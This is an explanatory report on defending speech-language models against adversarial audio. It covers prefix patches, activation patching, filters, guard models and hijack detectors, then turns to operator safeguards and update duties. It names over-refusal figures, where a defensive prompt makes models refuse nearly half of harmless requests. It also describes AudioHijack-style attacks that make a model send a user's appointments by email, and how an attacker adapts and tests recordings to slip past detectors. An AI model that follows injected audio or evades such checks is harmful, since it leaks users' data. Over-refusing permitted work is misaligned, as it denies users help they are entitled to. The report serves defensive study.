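$E_x\left[KL\left(\pi_{safe}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{old}(\cdot \mid [P; x])\right)\right]$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $\pi$ is the set of probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. A provider may not have these probabilities if the safer model belongs to someone else, so Arif and colleagues used only its written answers. They trained the prefix to reproduce those answers, and then to prefer them to the old model's. They discarded pairs in which the two answers were about equally safe or the preferred one was still harmful.

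For Llama-2-7B, a text model from Meta, the prefix adds 0.003% to the number of parameters. It consists of 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, which at two bytes per number comes to

$50 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \approx 0.4$ MB

The model takes up about 14 GB. On a connection of 10 megabits per second, the prefix patch would download in a third of a second and the model in about three hours. An adapter with comparable safety gains needed roughly 200 times as many parameters as the prefix, or about 80 MB.

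The prefix made text models less toxic, less biased, and better at refusing harmful requests. On toxicity and gender bias, it came close to the safer models it imitated, while a plain written instruction to give safe responses helped only slightly.

The method should be mechanically possible in a speech-language model, because the adapter puts sound into the same sequence of vectors as text. Qwen2-Audio's language model also uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prefix of the same length would be just as small. But Arif and colleagues tested how text models respond to awkward typed prompts. A prefix that teaches a model to refuse might do nothing about a hidden order to send an email, because such an order isn't harmful content.

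A fix that ships as a small file, such as a prefix, saves the operator a long download, and a repackager could add it to an existing release without much work. But the operator still has to hear about it, and anyone running a fine-tuned derivative has to find out whether a prefix made for the original model works on their version.

### SPIRIT's activation patching

The best-known robustness figure for a defence of speech-language models is the 99% that Djanibekov and colleagues report for SPIRIT. SPIRIT uses activation patching, the technique from the backdoor study, to replace some of the values inside a running copy each time a recording arrives. It sends no update, and the operator has to install the software that replaces the values.

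The method starts by finding the neurons that react most strongly to adversarial noise. A neuron here is one unit of the network, and its activation is the number it produces. For each neuron, Djanibekov and colleagues compare the activation $a$ on a clean recording $x$ with the activation on its attacked version $x'$, and average the difference over the $N$ positions in the sequence:

$d = \frac{|a(x'_1) - a(x_1)| + \dots + |a(x'_N) - a(x_N)|}{N}$

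They rank the neurons by this difference and select the top few per cent, either in the audio encoder or in the language model. For the selected neurons, they then substitute the clean value for the attacked one:

$a(x') \leftarrow a(x)$

The rest of the network runs as usual. They also tried adding 1 to the selected activations, and setting them to zero.

An operator doesn't have the clean version of an attacker's recording, so Djanibekov and colleagues suggest running a noise-reduction program on the recording and taking the replacement values from the result. The table gives their main results on Qwen2-Audio. The chat score is a language model's rating, from 1 to 10, of answers to harmless questions. The last two columns give the percentage of words that Qwen2-Audio gets wrong when it transcribes clear speech and more difficult speech.

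| Defence | Attacks stopped | Chat score | Errors, clear speech | Errors, difficult speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% | 5.25% |
| Noise reduction alone | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% | 6.80% |
| Faint white noise | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.25% | 21.30% |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.86% | 6.41 | 2.86% | 6.27% |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 96.34% | 6.80 | 3.15% | 5.89% |
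| Patching 20% of language-model neurons | 99.05% | 6.83 | 3.66% | 6.69% |
| Adding 1 to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 100% | 5.97 | 85.93% | 90.68% |

Patching in the language model keeps the chat score at its original level, though the model makes somewhat more transcription errors. The last row shows why a defence needs to be tested on ordinary tasks as well as on attacks. That defence stops every attack because it badly damages the model's ability to understand speech. The scoring checked replies for phrases such as "Sure" and "Here's", so a garbled reply counted as a successful defence.

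The 99% comes from a version of patching that an operator could not run. When Djanibekov and colleagues measured how many attacks patching stopped, they took the replacement values from the original clean recordings. When they measured its effect on ordinary tasks, they took them from the noise-reduction program, as an operator would have to, so the safety and usefulness figures describe different versions of the method. The version an operator could run probably also stops most of these attacks, since noise reduction alone stopped 99.2%. In that case, much of the protection would come from a simple audio filter, and patching would mainly limit the damage the filter does to ordinary conversation.

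The current implementation also triples the computation for each request, and noise reduction adds more. A server could handle the extra load, but a phone or a Raspberry Pi that barely keeps up with speech would fall behind.

Djanibekov and colleagues did not test SPIRIT against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. They computed the adversarial recordings against the undefended model and then switched the defence on. They argue that their attacker was already highly capable because it could compute gradients through the whole model, so weaker attackers need no separate test. That reasoning holds for attackers who know less, but it does not cover one who computes gradients with the defence running.

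### Filters and the missing frequencies

Random noise, one of the older defences, disturbs the pattern that a calculated alteration to the audio depends on. *SpeechGuard*, a 2024 paper with the same short title as the later work on backdoors, reported that adding noise gave "reasonable robustness" against adversarial audio. But the table above shows that even the faintest noise Djanibekov and colleagues tried quadrupled the errors on difficult speech, and with the loudest, the model got more than half of those words wrong.

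A filter that removes only some frequencies might do less damage. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether the attack is concentrated in particular frequencies. (They are not the team behind AudioHijack.) They used a form of AdvWave to compute jailbreaks for 520 harmful requests on Qwen2-Audio, and 76.7% succeeded. They then split the frequency range up to 8 kHz into eight bands and removed the attacker's alteration from one band at a time. Removing it from the top band cut the success rate to 5.4%.

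Filtering out the highest frequencies looks like a simple fix, because people can understand speech without them. In a test that divided the spectrum more finely, removing only the alteration between about 7.5 and 8 kHz cut the attack's success rate to 10%, but the team considers this result unresolved because it lacks a matched comparison. A traditional telephone line carries nothing above about 3.4 kHz, so it would probably have stopped many of the same recordings from working.

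However, an attacker who knows about the filter can compute an alteration that avoids the frequencies it removes. Chen, Kim and colleagues tried this in a pilot with 20 requests. The attack succeeded at most 40% of the time when the alteration could use only one or two of the bands they tested, but 86% of the time on average when it could use a random half of the frequency components. The sample is small, but the difference is large. To be dependable, a filter would have to block most of the spectrum, which would also make it harder for the model to understand speech.

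### Warnings and guard models

A written warning is the easiest fix to install. Chen and colleagues, the AudioHijack team, gave Voxtral-Mini a prompt with examples of harmless and hijacked conversations, then replayed their existing attack recordings. The attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for every kind of misbehaviour except false refusals and phishing links, where it fell further. This was an easy test for the defence, because the team had made the recordings without the warning in place.

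Warnings seem to work much better against jailbreaks that don't use gradients. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared a defensive prompt with VoiceShield, a Whisper-based classifier that screens recordings before they reach the model. The tests used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on ten open-weight models. In the two attacks with repeated attempts, the attacker had 20 versions of each request and needed only one to work.

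| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request wrapped in a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 voices and speaking styles | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 edits to the sound | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
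| *Harmless requests refused* | *17.1%* | *30.7%* | *46.1%* |

VoiceShield almost eliminates jailbreaks that state their purpose openly. It barely helps when attackers vary the accent, emotion or age of the voice, presumably because they need only one voice that the classifier misjudges. The warning prompt reduces every attack considerably, but the models then refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. These requests evidently resemble harmful ones, since even undefended models refused 17.1% of them. Ordinary callers would therefore get fewer refusals, but an operator whose customers complained would probably still delete the prompt.

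Delay is a smaller problem. VoiceShield added 0.136 seconds per request but saved time on the requests it blocked, because the model didn't have to answer them. The prompt sped up replies, but mainly by shortening them.

The results for the defensive prompt and the AudioHijack warning seem to conflict on whether such prompts work, most likely because the attacks differed. Feng and colleagues tested jailbreaks that work by persuasion or trial and error, and an instruction to be careful makes the model harder to persuade. AudioHijack computes a sound that draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, including the warning. This explanation is tentative because the models and warnings also differed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive white-box attacks.

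### Detecting a hijacked reply

The self-check mentioned earlier, in which the model compares its own reply with the user's request, caught 28% of AudioHijack's injections. It did best on openly malicious replies and missed almost every case where the attack made the model refuse or claim it couldn't hear the audio. Those replies look like ordinary malfunctions and don't conflict with the user's request.

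Chen and colleagues also tried comparing the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each token. They hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much the scores changed:

$D = KL(p \,\|\, p_{masked}) + KL(p_{masked} \,\|\, p)$

Here $p$ is the model's prediction with all the audio and $p_{masked}$ is its prediction with part of it hidden. A calculated attack should be more fragile than ordinary speech, so hiding audio should affect the two differently. Chen and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked recording a more suspicious score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Their detector's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how much audio they hid. When the detector was set to miss attacks at the same rate as it flagged harmless recordings, both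 error rates were between 21% and 36%.

Distorting the sound worked even less well. WaveGuard, a method designed for speech recognisers, compares a recording's transcripts before and after a distortion such as resampling or filtering. A speech-language model may not produce a transcript, so Chen and colleagues compared the logits instead. All four distortions they tried had an AUC below 0.6. They suspect that the distortions fail to remove an echo-like alteration.

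Their most successful detector uses the model's attention. For each parallel attention unit in each layer, they subtract the model's attention to the user's request from its attention to the recording. They compress the list of differences and fit a straight dividing line between harmless and attacked examples. Of the recordings the detector flagged, 98% were attacks (precision), and it flagged 93% of all attacks (recall).

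This is also the one detector that the team tested against an adaptive attacker. They recomputed the recordings so that these drew less attention to themselves. The attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points, while the detector's precision fell to 90% and its recall to 69%. As an illustration, an attack that originally worked 90% of the time would get past the detector in about

$0.90 \times 0.07 \approx 6\%$

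of attempts. The adapted attack would do so in about

$0.80 \times 0.31 \approx 25\%$

if detection and success are independent. The detector is still useful, since 25% is far better than 90%, but an attacker who prepares for it does about four times as well as one who doesn't.

### The cost of false alarms

These tests contain far more attacks than an operator would ever see. Assume that 1 clip in 10,000 is adversarial. Among 10,000 clips, the self-check then produces on average

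$1 \times 0.28 = 0.28$ true detections and $9{,}999 \times 0.04 \approx 400$ false alarms

so only about 0.07% of its alarms are real. The next table makes the same calculation for the other detectors. Chen and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the attention detector, so the rates here are derived from its precision and recall on the assumption that the test contained equal numbers of harmless and attacked recordings.

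| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless clips flagged | True detections per 10,000 clips | False alarms per 10,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 28% | 4% | 0.28 | 400 |
| Logit comparison, best setting | 79% | 21% | 0.79 | 2,100 |
| Attention | 93% | about 1.9% | 0.93 | about 190 |
| Attention, adaptive attacker | 69% | about 7.7% | 0.69 | about 770 |

The false-alarm rate is higher in the last row even though the attacker can't change the harmless recordings. The team probably refitted the dividing line after the attack changed, when the two groups of recordings were closer together.

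A household that plays its assistant 50 clips a day would take 200 days to reach 10,000 clips. In that time, the self-check would give two false warnings a day and would probably miss the one real attack. People soon stop reading warnings that are wrong this often. The attention detector would give about one false warning a day and would probably catch the attack, unless the attacker had prepared for the detector.

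An operator could require both detectors to raise an alarm before acting. If their errors were independent, this would leave about eight false alarms in 10,000 clips but catch only 26% of attacks. Attacks may also be much rarer than assumed, in which case nearly every alarm would be false whichever detector she uses. These detectors are therefore easier to justify where a false alarm does little harm, for example if the software only keeps a flagged clip for later inspection.

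### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, the provider attacks the model while training it and teaches it to respond correctly anyway. In its general form it solves

$\min_\theta \sum_k \max_{\|\delta_k\| \leq \epsilon} L(M_\theta(x_k + \delta_k), s_k)$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_k$ for a recording and $s_k$ for the safe reply to it. The inner part looks for the alteration $\delta_k$ that makes the safe reply least likely. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that reply likely again. An attack computed with gradients is therefore part of the training, which is a better starting point than fixing the model first and attacking it afterwards.

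In *Defending Speech-enabled LLMs Against Adversarial Jailbreak Threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) developed such training for models that take speech. They point out that it has been little explored for these models because training data is scarce and the training takes a lot of computation. According to Feng and colleagues, the training used synthetic harmful recordings and made the model safer than standard safety training did. The model combines a speech encoder with FLAN-T5, which is older and smaller than the language models in current voice agents, so the result may not apply to those agents.

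The inner search makes adversarial training compute-intensive. If it takes ten steps, each training example needs about ten extra passes through the network, and ten steps may be too few. The attack by Djanibekov and colleagues needed between 600 and 800 steps to succeed on 80% of requests to Qwen2-Audio. Running that many for every example is hardly practical, so a provider trains against weaker attacks than the ones its model will face. An attacker who spends an hour on a single recording can search much further. Training can still make the attacker search longer or use louder alterations, and either would help operators.

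The text experiments on Gemini suggest that a fix would only partly hold. Google DeepMind's retraining cut the average success rate of new attacks from 89% to 42%. It took repeated rounds, and operators of an open-weight model would have to install a new file after each one.

### Attacking the defence at home

When a provider publishes a fix for a local model, the attacker can install it too. He then replaces the undefended model in his calculation with the defended one:

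$\min_{x'} E_z\left[L(M_D(x', z), r)\right] + \lambda S(x')$

Here $M_D$ is the model with the defence running, $r$ is the reply the attacker wants, and $z$ is any random noise the defence adds. $S$ is the detector's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ sets how much he cares about avoiding detection. The formula covers each defence in this section. A learned prefix or a warning is part of $M_D$. He handles random noise by averaging over many samples of it, as earlier attackers averaged over simulated rooms. If a noise-reduction program blocks the gradient, he can try a smooth approximation of the program, much as AudioHijack does with rounding in discrete-token models.

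He may fail, since some defences leave no alteration that is both effective and quiet. But he can keep trying without anyone noticing, and he can check each result before he uses it. This second advantage makes a detector's recall misleading. Suppose that the adaptive attack escapes the attention detector 31% of the time, and that the attacker makes several recordings and tests each one on his own copy of the detector. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of five escapes is

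$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 84\%$

He then distributes only the recording that worked. Even with the unadapted attack, which escapes detection 7% of the time, he would have an 89% chance of getting at least one undetected recording in 30. Making all 30 would take him 15 hours, at about half an hour each, on the hardware that Chen and colleagues used. The outcomes may not be independent, because a detector that catches one recording may catch all similar ones, but he can vary the music, the speech and the wording of the target reply.

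A host can keep its detector secret. To test an attack against it, the attacker would have to send his 30 recordings to the host's servers, where the detector may flag a failed attempt. If the host's model has published weights, he could still compute the attack, but he couldn't check in private whether it evades the detector.

The choice of test recordings also matters. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,495 adversarial recordings and found that none of the models tested was consistently robust. An automated search for small distortions that preserved the meaning then weakened the models' safety further. As in the Gemini tests, a fixed set of recordings therefore tends to make a fix look better than it is. So far, only the attention detector and the frequency experiment have been tested on recordings computed to get around the obstacle. An operator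 can't judge from SPIRIT's 99% or the prompt results how long the protection would last.

### What defenders can do with the weights

Published weights also help the people who build defences. Outside researchers developed SPIRIT and the attention detector, which both read values inside the model. With a closed model, only the provider could have developed or checked these defences.

Inspection can also correct a mistaken theory before someone builds a fix on it. When Chen, Kim and colleagues ranked their eight frequency bands by importance to the attack, the ranking closely followed how much of the alteration's energy was in each band, with a correlation of 0.95. The top band had seemed special largely because the attack had put so much energy there. They also recorded how the attack changed the model's internal values in each layer. Changes in later layers were more closely related to the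 attack's success, but swapping values in one layer at a time did not identify a layer that caused it, so defenders do not yet have a single faulty part of the network to repair.

The attacker has the same access to the weights, research and code as the defender, but an easier task. He needs one recording that works, while the defender has to anticipate all of them and then get the fix installed. A provider can narrow the gap by attacking its own fix before release, with the defence running and at least as much computation as an attacker would use. The AudioHijack team did this for its attention detector, so an operator who reads the results knows roughly how much protection would remain once attackers adapted to it.

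## What can the operator of a local model do?

An operator can't count on getting a fix or on the model resisting an attack, but she can control which recordings it receives, which tools it can use, and what has to happen before an email leaves her computer.

Suppose a consultant runs Voxtral-Mini on her own machine to summarise recordings. She has connected it to her calendar and email so that it can arrange meetings. A stranger sends her a recorded interview that he has altered using the model's published weights.

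### From a recording to an email

The consultant asks for a summary. The model begins its reply with the attacker's words, a statement that it will list her appointments and send them to his address. It then produces a calendar tool call, and the program around the model carries out the call and adds the appointments to the model's input. Next, the model produces an email tool call containing the attacker's address and her appointments, and the program sends the message.

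The attack therefore works only if an ordinary program acts on the model's text twice, and the consultant can change that program. The table shows where each safeguard would help and the evidence for it.

| Safeguard | Effect on the unwanted email | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Record of model versions | Shows whether a warning applies to her copy | Reasoned advice |
| Provider's notices | She can install a fix or disconnect email in time | Reasoned advice |
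| Outside audio treated as data | The session that hears the interview can't send email | Design argument |
| Fewer tools, limited network access | The program rejects the stranger's address | Tests with text attacks |
| Confirmation on screen | The email waits for her approval | One audio result, small user studies |
| Local logs | She finds out what left and which recording caused it | Reasoned advice |
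| Testing a replacement | She sees whether the new model sends the email too | Reasoned advice, text experiments |
| Off switch | Stops further emails but can't recall sent ones | Reasoned advice |

### Knowing which model is running

The record can be a text file. For each machine, it should list the model's exact revision, the person or company that compressed or fine-tuned it, the file's checksum, the software that runs it and the tools it can call. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which recommends a trusted registry of outside components and an approved list of tools and versions. A record doesn't stop attacks, but without one the consultant can't tell whether a warning about Voxtral-Mini applies to her.

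The operator should follow the model provider's page, the page of whoever made her compressed copy, and the application's release notes, because a fix may reach them at different times or never get beyond the provider's page. A notice is useful even before a fix exists, because she can disconnect the email tool that day, which takes a minute and doesn't require a new model.

### Keeping outside audio away from the tools

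Telling the model to ignore instructions in recordings is not enough, since AudioHijack mostly got past such a warning. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers solved this by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from everything in its input. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete solution, and recommends limiting what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

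He endorses the rule that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The consultant wouldn't let a stranger send email from her account, so a model listening to the stranger's interview shouldn't be able to either. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) is stricter, requiring that untrusted input be unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in.

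The operator can keep outside audio away from the model's tools by running two separate sessions. The first processes recordings, has no tools, and returns text for the operator to read. The second takes the operator's own requests and can use the calendar and email, but never receives outside audio. A malicious recording could still make the first session produce a false summary or a phishing link. It could also make that session produce a summary that contains instructions, so the program should not pass the text to the second session.

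Separating the user's requests from recorded audio is easy when the recordings arrive as files and the user types, but much harder when both reach the same microphone. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tests agents on malicious instructions that overlap with the user's own speech. In that situation, the program cannot reliably tell which sounds came from the user. The cautious choice is to treat everything from an open microphone as untrusted and rely on limits and confirmation for any action that matters.

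### Fewer tools and fewer addresses

To steal private data, an attacker needs access to it and a way to send it out. The operator can prevent the theft by removing either one. Chen and colleagues gave their test agents tools for searching the web, downloading files, reading the calendar and sending email, but an assistant that only summarises recordings needs none of these.

If the consultant wants to keep the calendar tool, she can limit its access. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *General AI security for organisations* recommends giving an AI tool access to only the folders and mailboxes it needs, and separating read and write permissions where possible. A calendar tool that returns only free and busy times for the next two weeks provides enough information to arrange a meeting but little that a thief could use.

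Removing the email tool isn't enough if web search remains, because a search query or web address can carry her appointments to an outside server. She should therefore block outgoing connections from the model and its tools, except the few she has chosen.

Sometimes she will want the assistant to act on a recording, for example to summarise an interview and email the summary to her colleague Priya. The program can then take the recipient from her request before the model processes the interview. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a check of this kind for text agents. In its example, a poisoned tool result contains instructions to send money and data to Mallory. The software finds no permission for that recipient, blocks both actions and continues with the user's requested payment to Alice. Such a check would stop the attacker from redirecting the consultant's email, although he could still corrupt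 the summary.

Safeguards outside the model have worked well against text attacks. *AgentVisor* (2026) put a supervising layer around an agent based on GPT-4o, which cut the success rate of the most effective indirect injection from 45.1% to 0.7%. Nobody has shown the same result for adversarial audio. But a rule that checks only the tool call, such as one that blocks messages to unfamiliar addresses, should carry over fairly well because the call is text whether the attack arrives as text or audio.

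### Asking before sending

Voxtral-Mini's result on the calendar-and-email attack gives some direct evidence for confirmation. The attacker's words appeared in the model's reply in 89% of attempts, so the recording had usually taken control. But the model went through with the tool calls in only 63% of attempts. A few of those calls had faulty syntax or the wrong arguments, which left an overall success rate of

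$0.63 \times 0.97 \times 0.96 \approx 59\%$

Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the model's frequent requests for confirmation. A well-timed request can therefore stop an attack that already controls the model's reply. The evidence is limited to one model and one type of action, and most attempts still succeeded.

A model's habit of asking is weaker protection than a rule in software because the attacker manipulates the model's behaviour, which includes that habit. These recordings weren't designed to suppress the question, but an attacker who has the weights can optimise a recording to do so and test it on his own copy. The habit could also disappear when someone fine-tunes the model or the consultant installs a new version.

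The operator also can't rely on instructions to make a model check whether an action is needed. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studied how phone agents respond to permission pop-ups. Prompts that told the agents to consider whether the task needed the permission improved their decisions in some cases, but not reliably across models and tasks.

With a software rule, the program holds every email until the consultant clicks a button. The recording can change what the model requests, but the email still needs the consultant's click. The six agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, lists sending email outside the organisation as one such action.

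The approval also has to be for the right email. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that approval protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that follows. A spoken "yes" can fail both conditions. The microphone might pick up the word from a recording, and in the Gemini notification attack users said yes to one question while the software applied their answer to another. The program should instead display the email's recipients and text, taken from the tool call and not from the model's description of it.

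Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that emails a report to the user's boss, as requested, but also blind-copies the attacker. They had 15 language models act as approvers. All of them approved the email when shown the agent's own description and refused it when shown a card built from the actual call, which listed both recipients. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how often a human would notice the extra address. Moving the approval to a separate phone brought no measurable benefit over a trusted window on the same machine. The consultant probably doesn't need a separate phone unless the attacker has compromised the computer as well as the model.

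User approval is a weak safeguard. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits before a study. Only three said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had shown a command without making its effect clear. The first sample is very small and the second includes only cases where something went wrong, but both suggest that approval requests lose their value if they appear constantly.

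Asking the user for permission less often helps. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent made 84% fewer permission requests when it could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where mistakes do limited damage. That reduction would turn 50 requests a day into eight. The consultant's program could email people she writes to regularly without asking her first. That exception should not apply to any session that has received outside audio, because the attacker may be one of her contacts.

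People often use voice because they are cooking or driving, which makes on-screen confirmation awkward. The program can save the email as a draft until the user next looks at a screen, and for most emails the delay does no harm.

### Keeping local logs

A useful log contains the request, the recording, the model version, the model's full reply, every tool call with its arguments, and the user's approvals. If the consultant finds an email to an unknown address, she can use the log to trace the email to the interview, replay the recording and send it to the provider.

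She needs to keep the recording uncompressed, since compression may remove the alteration. At 16,000 samples per second and two bytes per sample, an hour of audio takes up

$16{,}000 \times 2 \times 3{,}600 \approx 115$ MB

An hour of audio a day for 30 days comes to about 3.5 GB, which is manageable on a laptop. The recordings never have to leave her machine, so logging intrudes on privacy much less than it would at a hosted service. It still affects the privacy of the other speakers, so she should have old files deleted automatically.

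The agent must not be able to alter the log. In one scenario from the six agencies, an agent that installs security patches also has broad permission to write files, and a malicious employee gets it to delete the firewall logs by adding a casual request. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs. In the consultant's case, the surrounding program should write the log to a folder that none of the model's tools can reach.

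David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine his attack and leaves traces in the process. This helps less if the attacker has refined the recording on his own copy of the model, so the consultant's log is more useful for working out what happened than for warning her beforehand.

### Testing a replacement

Before installing a new model, the consultant should run it with an invented calendar and an email tool that writes messages to a file. *Piggybacking on Perception* uses a similar setup with more than 50 simulated tools. It first records what an agent does with a clean request, then compares that with what the agent does when the audio contains an injected instruction. She can do the same with her own recordings and any attack samples researchers have published. The clean runs are just as important because they show whether the new model still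 understands her clients and writes valid tool calls.

A small test can rule out only fairly high success rates. If she plays an attack 50 times and it never works, the true success rate could still be as high as

$1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$

because an attack with that rate would fail 50 times in a row in 5% of such tests. Old recordings also make a new model look safer than it is, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini. Computing fresh ones takes hardware and skills that most operators lack. A good result is therefore a reason to install the model, but not to remove the confirmation window.

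The operator should keep the old model file in case the replacement fails on something the test missed. If she goes back to it, the old weakness will return, so she should disconnect the model from email until she has a better version.

### Switching the assistant off

If the consultant discovers the unwanted email, she needs to stop the assistant first and work out what went wrong afterward. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's technical standard, calls for kill switches, a way to restore the last safe state, and secure decommissioning. At home, the equivalent is a button or command that ends the program and cuts off its access to her accounts. It shouldn't be a spoken command to the model, since a hijacked model might not carry it out.

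The most dependable way to cut off the assistant's email access is to revoke its password or access token at the email provider. This works even if another copy of the program is still running. Before turning the assistant back on, the operator should check for scheduled tasks and saved notes that the attacker may have planted. The program could also hold outgoing mail for ten minutes, which would give her some chance of stopping a message she had approved by mistake.

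### Updates for phones, cars and appliances

Few people who buy an oven with a built-in speech model will keep version records or write rules for tool calls, so the manufacturer has to do this for them. It can if it builds in a way to send updates, which gives it much of the control that a hosted service has, even though the model runs locally.

Signed updates work as follows. The maker computes a hash $H$, a kind of checksum, from the new model file $F$ and its version number $v$. It signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret. Each device carries the matching public key from the factory and installs the file only if

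$Verify(K_{public}, H(F, v), s) = true$ and $v > v_{installed}$

where $s$ is the signature. The first condition stops someone who controls the network or the download server from substituting a model with a backdoor. The second stops him from sending a genuine but outdated model with a known weakness. The device writes the new file to spare storage, starts it, runs a few checks and returns to the old one if they fail. For Gemma 4 E2B compressed to four bits, the spare copy needs about 2.5 GB, which is trivial in a phone but may be a real cost in an appliance.

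A signature shows where a file came from, but not whether the model is safe. Anyone who stole the signing key could install their own model on every device, so the maker should keep the key offline and have a way to replace it.

Makers can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a small group of devices first. If a new model fails on one device in 1,000, a first group of 3,000 has a $1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$ chance of including at least one that fails. A car should install the update while parked, and its voice assistant shouldn't control the updater.

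Automatic updates can shorten exposure considerably. The earlier worked example assumed that 30% of copies never get a fix and that the rest get it with a time constant of 90 days. Suppose instead that 5% never get it and the time constant is seven days. The share still vulnerable after 30 days is then

$0.05 + 0.95e^{-30/7} \approx 6\%$

instead of 80%, and the average exposure in the first year falls from 171 days to about 25. These numbers are again invented, and the clock starts only when the maker has a fix to send. If the provider of the open-weight model is slow, the maker can still use the channel to change the rules around the model. An update that stops an assistant from emailing unknown addresses might be a few kilobytes, and needs no retraining.

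### Hobbyists, offline devices and abandoned products

A hobbyist who runs a local model has to do the maintenance that a manufacturer would otherwise do. She can write a script that checks the model's repository each week and notifies her of changes without installing them. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve what the agents do. Taken literally, this advice rules out connecting a home assistant to a work email account. Many people will connect one anyway, and for them a fixed list of recipients and a confirmation window offer the most protection for the effort, since both take little code and work without a new model.

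A device without a network connection can't send anyone's calendar by email, so the attack in this example fails. An altered recording could still make it give a false summary or operate any machinery it controls. Its owner can update it from a memory stick, and the device can check the update's signature offline, but someone has to remember to do this.

Abandoned products are the hardest case. Once the maker stops signing updates, the signature check that blocked malicious files also blocks any repair written by the owner or a volunteer. A responsible maker could use its last update to disable email, payments and other risky tools, or to let owners install their own software. If it does neither, the owner can still revoke the device's access to her accounts through her email and calendar providers.

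## Who must fix a released speech model?

European law fairly clearly requires a company that sells a voice product to keep it secure. The duties of the company that published the model's weights are much less clear, and a hobbyist who runs the model at home has no one to demand a fix from. After AudioHijack, the researchers and the companies each decided for themselves how to respond, with no legal duty dictating what they did.

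### What happened after AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues told Microsoft and Mistral about the attack before publishing it, according to CyberInsider, which doesn't report how long the companies had to prepare. The researchers presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026 and released their code and data publicly. IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineering association behind the conference, asked both companies for comment, and Mistral did not answer.

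In a reply reprinted by Futurism, Microsoft pointed out that the researchers had tested the model through "controlled, direct interactions". It said that in practice models are often part of larger applications, and that it offers developers tools and guidance for adding further protection.

Microsoft has a point, since a rule in the surrounding program can stop a hijacked model from sending an email. But in its reply, Microsoft leaves that work to developers and doesn't mention any change to Phi-4-Multimodal, which it both hosts and publishes. Microsoft could at least have replaced or filtered the hosted copy itself. Chen and colleagues' web page for their paper links to press coverage but not to a fix or security notice from either company.

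Most operators would have heard of the attack through the press, which described it inaccurately. Futurism called the altered sound "completely undetectable to the human ear" and warned that a video playing in the background could hijack a smart speaker. The experiments used no human listeners or loudspeakers. A reader might therefore mute a smart speaker but leave email connected to an agent that downloads voice messages, even though the agent is much closer to what Chen and colleagues tested.

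### Disclosure when old copies stay in use

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker about a flaw privately, allow time for a fix (often 90 days), and then publish. The deadline keeps the maker from delaying indefinitely, and the wait gives users a chance to install the fix before attackers learn the details. This worked well with the Gemini notification attack, which Google had fixed on its servers months before SafeBreach published.

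A provider of open weights can also prepare a fix in private, but it must distribute the fix publicly. Attackers can learn what to look for from the notice explaining why operators should update, and they can download both versions and compare them. Many copies then stay vulnerable for a long time. Using the invented figures from the earlier worked example, a researcher who waited 90 days after the fix would give 44% of copies time to update. Extending the wait from six months to a year would add only 8%, and some copies would never update however long she waited.

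Deciding whom to tell is also hard. AudioHijack worked on models from many providers, but Chen and colleagues name only Microsoft and Mistral among those they notified. A complete list would include everyone who has compressed or fine-tuned one of these models, and even the provider does not know who many of them are. A private warning to all of them would soon leak. Only a public notice can reach operators whom nobody can identify.

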